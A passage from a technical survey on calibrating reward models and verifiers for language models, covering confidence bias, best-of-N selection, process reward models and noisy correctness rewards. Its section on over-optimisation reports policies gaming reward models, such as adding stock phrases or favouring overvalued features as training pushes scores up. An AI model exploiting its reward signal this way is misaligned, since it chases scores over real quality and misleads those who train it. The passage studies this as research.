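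The PPO-C formula helps explain this. For a reply with an above-average score, the reward rises linearly with the stated confidence s, so the policy does best by stating full confidence, even if the reply is only slightly better than average. For a below-average reply, it does best by stating none. A proper scoring rule would instead reward a policy with a 70 percent chance of being right for reporting 0.7. PPO-M likewise teaches only that high confidence should beat low confidence, or the reverse. PPO-C also treats a reply that scores above average as if it were correct.

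Leng and colleagues extended the first fix to DPO, and this cut Mistral-7B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 29 to 10 percent. Extra training on the same pairs without confidence scores lowered it to 21 percent, so the confidence scores account for a little over half of the improvement.

Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

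Their remedy removes a direction that represents hedging from the reward model's hidden state before the model computes its score. This direction is the difference between the model's average hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Afterwards, the reward models preferred hedged answers on questions they would otherwise get wrong and direct answers on questions they got right. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent.

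The same technique was less dependable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether it could pick the right answer. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which needed a weaker correction. A developer would have to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to hedge in the right places.

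When a program can check the answers, a developer can do without a learned reward model and reward the policy for calibrated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 3B was most overconfident when the reward covered only correctness, and well calibrated when the reward included a Brier score. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such a reward lowered ECE without improving AUROC. Before training, the models in that study reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of replies. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, so a policy that almost never reports low confidence has little chance to learn when it should.

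### Over-optimization

Even a reward model that doesn't score confident wording higher fails if the policy optimises against it for long enough. The score keeps rising while the quality of the replies levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues saw this in policies they trained for too long on AI-written labels. These policies answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies.

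Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurement in 2022. They replaced human judges, who are too slow and expensive to use at every stage of training, with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimised replies against the second model while tracking the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then declines.

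According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and in selection among sampled replies, and can begin before the first pass through the training data ends. Larger models may be less prone to it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of DPO-like methods in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

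Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. Their theory suggests increasing the permitted KL divergence in line with ln M, so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more units. The curve kept its shape when they drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed a third of the labels.

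The role of calibration is easiest to see in a small example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a prompt with three possible replies. The policy writes the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time, and their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose an evaluator gets the first two right but gives the third, which contains some feature it overvalues, a 0.95 chance of being acceptable. On ordinary replies its ECE is only 1.1 percent. Best-of-N selection then has these effects:

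| N | Evaluator's average confidence in the chosen reply | Chosen replies that are acceptable | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 74.3% | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 84.4% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 90.9% | 80.8% | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 94.3% | 46.6% | 47.7 points |

Selection helps up to about N = 4 and then does harm. The evaluator stays the same, but as N grows, the policy more often returns the reply that the evaluator gets wrong.

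Calibration on ordinary data can fix part of this. A set of 10,000 labelled replies would include about 200 of the third kind, enough for histogram binning to map a score of 0.95 to 0.4. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it preserves the ranking. But if the policy wrote the third reply once in a million times, the calibration set would probably contain none. Training could still find it, because with a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies a reply's odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

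Aouad and colleagues prove that if each reply's score is its expected true reward given all the preference data, then the average score equals the average true reward for every policy that chooses replies using those data. Optimizing against such scores can run out of useful information, but it cannot make the replies worse. The condition must hold for every reply, however rarely the original policy writes it, so the guarantee does not extend to an evaluator that is calibrated only on average over ordinary replies.

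Wang and colleagues altered reward models in several ways and used samples taken from the policy before training to predict how each change would affect the gap between the reward and the scores of two stronger reward models. In real training runs, the predicted ranking of six altered models closely matched the observed one after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, and the changes that had looked best were among the worst. The reversal still occurred when every reward model started with the same spread of scores, which rules out reward scale as the cause. When they instead replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the predicted order held through step 200.

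*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one common defence, which is to combine several reward models and penalise replies on which they disagree. This fails when all the models overvalue the same feature. The more direct defence is to label fresh replies from the current policy and check the reward model again, as Anthropic did with its weekly retraining in 2022. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence and repeating their calculation at later checkpoints. When they did so after lowering the reward for formatting, the policy's incentive had doubled at one value of β and changed sign at another.

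## Do step-by-step verifier scores match the chance of a correct answer?

When the policy changes, a reward model's scores can become unreliable. For a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the correct score itself also changes. Park and colleagues define the target as the *success probability* of a partial solution:

p = P(the policy reaches a correct final answer, given the problem and the steps so far).

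The chance that a policy (the model writing the solution) will reach a correct answer is different from whether the latest step is correct. Suppose a solution has correctly reduced a problem to a difficult integral. From there, a strong policy might succeed 80 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent, although the steps so far are identical. Before the first step, the success probability is the chance that the policy solves the whole problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it averages 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.23 for Llama-3.2-1B. A process reward model gives identical steps the same score whichever policy is continuing them, so it can't be calibrated for both a strong policy and a weak one.

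### Estimating the success probability

Researchers estimate p, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, by cutting the solution off after that step, having the policy finish it N times and counting the K continuations that reach the right answer. The estimate, K/N, is rough when N is small. If p is 0.5 and N is 8, there is a 29 percent chance that the estimate will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. These errors mostly average out within the bins of the expected calibration error (ECE), but they add p(1 − p)/N to the Brier score, so even a perfect verifier would score about 0.03 in this example.

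The method needs no human labels, only problems with known answers, but it takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues sampled 8 solutions to each of 500 training problems and continued every partial solution 8 times. At 20 steps per solution, that comes to 640,000 continuations for each policy.

Success probabilities must also be consistent from one step to the next. If the probability is 0.5 now, the probabilities after each possible next step must average 0.5, weighted by how likely the policy is to write that step. Over many runs, a calibrated verifier's average score should therefore stay the same as the solutions progress.

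### Verifier error and policy mismatch

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a verifier's error into two parts:

score − p_test = (score − p_label) + (p_label − p_test).

Here p_label is the success probability for the policy that produced the training labels, and p_test is the one for the policy now solving problems. The first bracket is the verifier's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the policies. If a verifier reports 0.9 where the labelling policy succeeds 80 percent of the time and the new policy 30 percent, the verifier's own error is 0.1 and the mismatch adds 0.5. More training data from the labelling policy can reduce only the verifier's own error.

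To measure the verifier's own error, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on problems with images and compared its scores with success rates from the same source as its training labels. The errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger for geometry problems from a dataset held out of training. When a weak policy with 2 billion parameters continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, a harder benchmark, but the verifier had not trained on those problems, so that result combines the verifier's own error with the error from changing the policy.

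A verifier can also look overconfident because its developers trained it for a task other than predicting success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes process reward models that detect wrong steps from those that predict success. A correct first step on a very hard problem should get a high score from an error detector and a low one from a success predictor.

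### Six policies and one verifier

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, then the best small open process reward model on a standard benchmark, with six policies on MATH500 and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder American competition. Its scores were usually higher than the chance of a correct answer, especially for weak policies and on AIME.

To correct them, they used *quantile regression*. They replaced the verifier's output layer with one that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability, and fine-tuned a small number of other weights. The loss for the β-quantile is

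β × (p̃ − r) if the prediction r is below the measured success rate p̃, and (1 − β) × (r − p̃) if it is above.

With β = 0.1, the penalty for predicting too high is nine times the penalty for predicting too low by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the success rate exceeds it 90 percent of the time. The table shows the ECE before and after this correction, using the median prediction.

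| Policy | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 | AIME problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% |

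The large improvements on AIME partly reflect how rarely these policies succeed. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4 percent of the problems, so a verifier that scored every step 0 would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the corrected verifier's.

Park and colleagues also report the average calibration error, which weights every bin equally regardless of size. On MATH500, this error worsened after correction, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly for R1-Qwen-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, while the ECE fell to 0.08. Most of the corrected scores for Llama on AIME must have been low and accurate, while the few high ones were still far off.

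Quantile regression generally did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits any non-decreasing map) and histogram binning. Those three methods use only the score, so a 0.9 on a routine exercise and a 0.9 on an AIME problem get the same correction. Fine-tuning the verifier with quantile regression lets the correction also depend on the text of the problem and the position of the step. The simpler maps worked best for weak policies on MATH500, where the scores were too high nearly everywhere.

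### How many solutions to draw

The rule for how many solutions to draw assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For the chance of at least one success to reach C, this must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.1), it needs 44 attempts for a 99 percent chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99). If the verifier overestimates p as 0.5, the model makes only 7 attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct is just 52 percent. Making 44 attempts when 7 would do wastes computation but doesn't reduce the chance of a correct answer. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10th percentile of the predicted success probability rather than the median.

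They applied the rule with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 solutions, and used the original verifier to choose the final answer. With uncorrected scores, the rule led to an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH500 problem, whichever policy was solving them. A problem gets just one solution only if the verifier's initial score is at least 0.99, so at least 96 percent of the problems scored that high before the verifier was given any steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

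| Policy | One attempt | Best of 64 | Rule, original scores | Rule, corrected scores | Average solutions drawn with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 22 |
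| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

With the original scores, the rule lost almost all the benefit of drawing 64 solutions, although the same verifier ranked solutions well enough to produce that benefit. With the corrected scores, it kept most of the benefit while drawing 36 to 77 percent fewer solutions. It also drew about four times as many solutions for problems at the hardest of the benchmark's five levels as for those at the easiest. On AIME, it drew 58 to 64 solutions on average, which reduced the number only slightly. The rule draws the maximum of 64 whenever the cautious estimate falls below about 7 percent.

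Calibration matters less when the original scores are less extreme. Using uncorrected scores from Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, led to 5.5 solutions per MATH500 problem. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4 percent accuracy this way, slightly more than the 83.5 percent it reached with corrected scores and 6.7 solutions. Correction still helped the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B, raising its accuracy from 32 to 36 percent, but required 41 solutions per problem.

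The formula also assumes that the verifier picks a correct solution whenever there is one. ReasonEval, a third process reward model, was fairly well calibrated from the start but poor at choosing correct solutions. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, its pick from 64 solutions was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a single attempt.

Park and colleagues prove that the rule's chance of success is at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is no smaller than the quantile level β. For C = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed chance is at most 89 percent. The proof assumes perfect selection, no limit on the number of solutions, and new problems drawn from the same population as the calibration problems. The guarantee therefore does not cover a verifier corrected on MATH problems and used on AIME.

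In beam search, the same rule can set how many partial solutions to keep or extend. R1-Qwen-7B solved 87 percent of MATH500 this way, compared with 83 percent with ordinary beam search, and used 37 percent of the usual number of generations. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Predicting the whole distribution

Quantile regression predicts only the percentiles chosen before training, and because it fits them separately, the predicted 70th percentile can be lower than the 60th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with *conditional optimal transport*. Optimal transport finds the map that moves one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared distance. For single numbers, this map preserves order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other. The map therefore gives every percentile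 of the target distribution.

The method learns a different map for each partial solution, based on the process reward model's hidden state. The map is the slope of a convex function. This slope never decreases, so the estimate for a higher percentile can't fall below the estimate for a lower one. A developer can get any percentile without retraining.

The full distribution also changes the sampling rule. Ma and colleagues average the chance of at least one success over the predicted values of p, then choose the smallest N for which this average reaches C. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its mean is 0.5, so the ordinary formula gives N = 7 for C = 0.99. But 7 solutions would include a success only 76 percent of the time, because all 7 often fail when p is 0.1. The averaged rule gives N = 38.

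With the Qwen verifier and the same six policies, optimal transport cut ECE by an average of 70 percent on MATH500 and 52 percent on AIME. The paper's own version of quantile regression cut it by 47 and 25 percent. The MATH500 figures include problems used for training, so the AIME comparison is the better test.

The results of Ma and colleagues don't establish that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues, because the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.77 before correction and 0.42 after it, while Park and colleagues report 0.51 and 0.07, so the starting points differ even though the policy and verifier are the same. The quantile-regression baseline was also simpler than the method of Park and colleagues, since it trained only a linear layer on fixed hidden states and didn't fine-tune the verifier.

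On AIME, optimal transport raised Math-Shepherd's expected calibration error (ECE) by 48 percent on average. For R1-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to verifiers whose scores rank solutions poorly, and say the method is also sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

### Learning from counts

Li and colleagues address the noise in the training labels. A standard process reward model learns to output K/N as if it were the true success probability. Their model, BetaPRM, instead predicts a Beta distribution over p, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. The higher κ is, the narrower the distribution, whose standard deviation is

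σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

For μ = 0.5, σ is 0.25 when κ is 3 and 0.05 when κ is 99. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count. Suppose a partial solution has μ = 0.5 and 16 continuations. If the distribution puts all its weight on p = 0.5, the probability of 8 successes is 0.196 and that of 12 is only 0.028. With κ = 2, every value of p is equally likely and every count has probability 0.059. Putting all the weight on p = 0.5 therefore gives a lower loss than κ = 2 when the count is near 8, but a higher loss when it is 12. A further penalty discourages high κ when μ is far from K/N.

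Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM from four open vision-language models and tested it on four benchmarks, mostly mathematics problems with images. When it chose among 16 solutions, with a penalty for those containing many uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model. It detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model.

They also used σ to save computation. Their procedure draws solutions in batches and stops when the leading solution's cautious score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise it goes back to a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution and continues from there. Compared with always drawing 16 solutions, this used 17 to 34 percent fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points.

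The concentration measures the model's confidence in its estimate of the success probability for the policy used to produce its labels, so it can't show that a weaker policy will succeed less often.

### Weighting twenty predictions

Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to correct for both policy mismatch and the verifier's own error. It makes 20 separate predictions of the success probability from one shared language model, then combines them in two stages. First, a small network weights the predictions by their estimated reliability for the given partial solution. It learned to estimate reliability from how well each prediction explained held-out counts. Second, the method multiplies each weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is the prediction, so that lower predictions count for more.

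The second stage strongly shifts weight toward lower predictions. If two predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 start with equal weight, the lower one ends up with 98 percent of the weight, and the combined score is 0.70 instead of 0.80. But the adjustment uses no information about the policy being scored, and the result can't be lower than the lowest prediction. If all 20 predictions are near 0.8 because the labelling policy succeeds that often, the score stays near 0.8 even if the policy being scored succeeds 30 percent of the time.

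Qiao and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks of questions with images, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. Some methods also used labels from that policy's continuations.

| Method | Uses labels from the test policy | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | No | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.186 | 56.5% |
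| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.126 | 56.8% |

BetaPRM had a higher ECE than the standard model but chose better solutions. BayesianPRM had the lowest ECE with or without labels from the policy, and adding those labels lowered its ECE by a third. Its advantage in accuracy was small, and results on single benchmarks varied by up to about a point between training runs. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy and no labels from it, BayesianPRM also had the lowest ECE, 0.158 compared with 0.226 for the standard model. Neither test used the weak 2-billion-parameter policy that had revealed the mismatch, so they provide little evidence of how well BayesianPRM corrects a large mismatch. Qiao and colleagues left out optimal transport because its code was not public.

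The verifier ranks solutions by the average score of their steps, so temperature scaling can change which solution ranks first, even though it never changes the order of individual scores. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.99 and 0.5 has a slightly lower average than one with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. At a temperature of 2, the averages become 0.70 and 0.64, and the order reverses.

### Coding agents

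Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a related method on coding agents, using 500 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A language model scored unfinished runs against a rubric, and the researchers treated each score as the probability that the agent would complete the task. Scores rose as runs got longer, but they did not become correspondingly better at predicting success, and they were especially inaccurate on long runs.

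A fixed threshold for abandoning failing runs would therefore be too lenient late in a run. The scores can still help compare unfinished runs of the same length, as the paper recommends. Calibrating the scores separately for each step number could remove the drift, but would require a group of sampled runs at every step.

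## How far can verifiers of final answers be trusted?

An outcome verifier, unlike a process reward model, has a fixed target, because whether a finished answer is correct does not depend on which model wrote it. But the probability that an accepted answer is correct still depends on how often the policy is right. If nearly all of a policy's answers are wrong, even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can accept more wrong answers than right ones.

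### From scores to written checks

The GPT-3 verifiers from 2021 learned only from whether each training solution reached the right final answer, so a solution that got there by faulty reasoning counted as correct. Even a small verifier improved the answers of a much larger model. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on rough cues instead of checking the work. Accuracy rose until the verifier was choosing among about 400 solutions per problem, then fell, probably because larger pools more often contained a wrong solution that the verifier scored too highly.

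In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write out a check before answering "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 checks because any one may contain a mistake. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for buying both, and a solution put the price of the pair at $8 instead of $16. A verifier that gives a score directly rated this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier rated it 0.0015. When a Gemma2-9B generative verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of school math problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 percent.

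Models need training to verify answers well. The reasoning model in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) at first gave nearly every answer a high score, but its ratings became much better calibrated after reinforcement learning trained it as a verifier. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether answers from eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, were correct. On general-knowledge questions and database queries, an untrained model's probability of "yes" had an ECE of 0.20 to 0.35, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the trained model. The trained model transferred well to answers from new models but less well to new datasets, where it needed recalibration on a small set of labels.

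*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that receives all the candidate answers to a problem at once, so it can use agreement among them when scoring each one. It was better calibrated than verifiers that score answers separately, and it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6 percent. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) measures confidence in an answer as the share of its checked claims that pass. These estimates were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.060.

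### Checking against a reference answer

Developers who train models on mathematics usually have a reference answer, and a program can compare the model's final answer with it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rule-based checkers on answers from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they recognised only 86 percent of correct answers on average, and 78 percent on the hardest dataset, because they failed to match equivalent forms such as 0.5π and 90°. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

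A checker's settings matter too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of the same correct rewrites.

Language models recognise more of these variants, but many also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed data in which eight language-model judges accepted 93 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's correct answers on MATH-500 and 51 percent of its wrong ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM was stricter. It rejected 39 percent of correct answers and accepted only 2 percent of wrong ones, though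 the wrong answers were artificially corrupted.

A language-model checker may still be worth using despite its mistakes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares 13 such checkers with a rule-based one and finds that a strong language-model checker matters most for training when answers are hard to check.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a share p of a policy's answers are correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, its hit rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. Out of all answers, it accepts tp that are correct and f(1 − p) that are wrong, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

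precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies this to a hypothetical verifier and to the measured error rates above, assuming the rates stay the same for every p.

| Verifier | t | f | Precision at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| Language-model verifier | 0.84 | 0.34 | 71% | 22% | 5% |
| Eight judges | 0.93 | 0.51 | 65% | 17% | 4% |
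| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 97% | 77% | 38% |

AceMath-7B-RM misses far more correct answers than the others, yet its approval is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct. A verifier's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, its hit rate divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is 19 for the hypothetical verifier and 30 for AceMath-7B-RM. When correct answers are rare, catching more of them raises precision only slightly. If 2 percent of answers are correct (p = 0.02), raising the hypothetical verifier's hit rate from 95 to 100 percent lifts precision from 28 to 29 percent. To reach 95 percent precision, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

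The same effect distorts scores that look like probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained their direct-scoring verifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If such a verifier is calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that a solution is correct. On a problem where only 2 percent of answers are correct, the same evidence gives a 16 percent chance.

### The resampling ceiling

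A common way to use a verifier is to keep drawing answers until it accepts one. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it accepts any given answer, the chance of returning a correct one within N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts make an acceptance more likely, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. With the hypothetical verifier and p = 0.02, 100 attempts include at least one correct answer 87 percent of the time, but the procedure returns a correct answer only 28 percent of the time, and more attempts can't raise that figure.

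Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach on two sets of programming problems. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from a weaker model. For several weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

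Wrong programs also do harm, such as by adding bugs to a product. If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when precision exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80 percent for c = 4. When a problem needs many attempts, each attempt tends to have a low chance of being correct, so precision tends to be low too. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 even when computation was free, and sometimes zero.

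Iyengar's later analysis confirms the ceiling, but it also finds that the share of a model's wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Weaker models can still have lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their passing programs is correct, because they write many more wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If 10 percent of a weak model's programs are correct and 1.5 percent of its wrong ones pass, its precision is 88 percent. If 87 percent of a strong model's programs are correct and 31 percent of its wrong ones pass, its precision is 96 percent.

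For verifiers that give scores, the ceiling depends partly on the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90 percent of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so. A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling if it cuts false positives more than true positives, but it also rejects correct answers, which can leave tasks unsolved when there are few attempts. With one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

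If we take the highest-scoring answer instead of any accepted one, accuracy depends on the verifier's precision at the very top of its scores, which can be higher or lower than its average precision across accepted answers. On MATH-500, a combined score from many verifiers picked correct answers 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score picked correct answers only about 43 percent of the time, less often than a single judge call.

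### Training on noisy correctness rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy receives a reward of 1 for an answer the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The average reward is therefore t for a correct answer and f for a wrong one. The policy learns from the difference, t − f, which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the language-model verifier. Precision, which matters for selecting answers, depends on the ratio t/f instead, so a verifier can be good for selection and poor for training, or the reverse.

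GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one:

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of answers that earn a reward.

On a problem with p = 0.02, this is 7.1 for a perfect verifier. It falls to 6.8 if the verifier rejects 10 percent of correct answers, but to 2.8 if it accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. In both cases t − f is 0.9. On very easy problems, rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones.

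*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found, in a controlled test, that false positives were more harmful than false negatives. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 percent on six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8 percent when the verifier rejected 10 percent of correct answers, and 46.8 percent when it accepted 10 percent of wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the policy improves when t − f is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Noise that leaves t − f positive would then slow learning without changing where it ends. Their experiments on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B showed the predicted change of direction at zero. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, making t − f 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0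 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise.

Other results contradict the claim that verifier errors only slow training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards, where t − f is still 0.4. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small Qwen2.5 models trained with a noisy verifier continued to perform worse than those trained with a clean one, even with many more answers per prompt. However, the prediction concerns unlimited training, and using more answers per prompt is not the same as training for longer.

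If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Their backward correction recovers the clean training signal on average, which amounts to replacing the reward r with

(r − f) / (t − f).

For the language-model verifier above, an accepted answer then receives a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so it must be applied afterwards. The correction also magnifies random variation when t − f is small. The forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that are rejected, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending some of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model.

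Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers added false rejections tied to formatting, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labelled set and applies the same pair to every question, so it can't correct errors concentrated on particular questions. In one study in the survey, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

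*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a generative verifier's confidence as the reward instead of 0 or 1. The training signal is the average confidence in correct answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. For a calibrated verifier, this equals the variance of its confidence divided by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that are correct. A verifier that reports p for every answer is calibrated, but its confidence has zero variance, so it gives the policy no training signal.

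### Errors tied to a style

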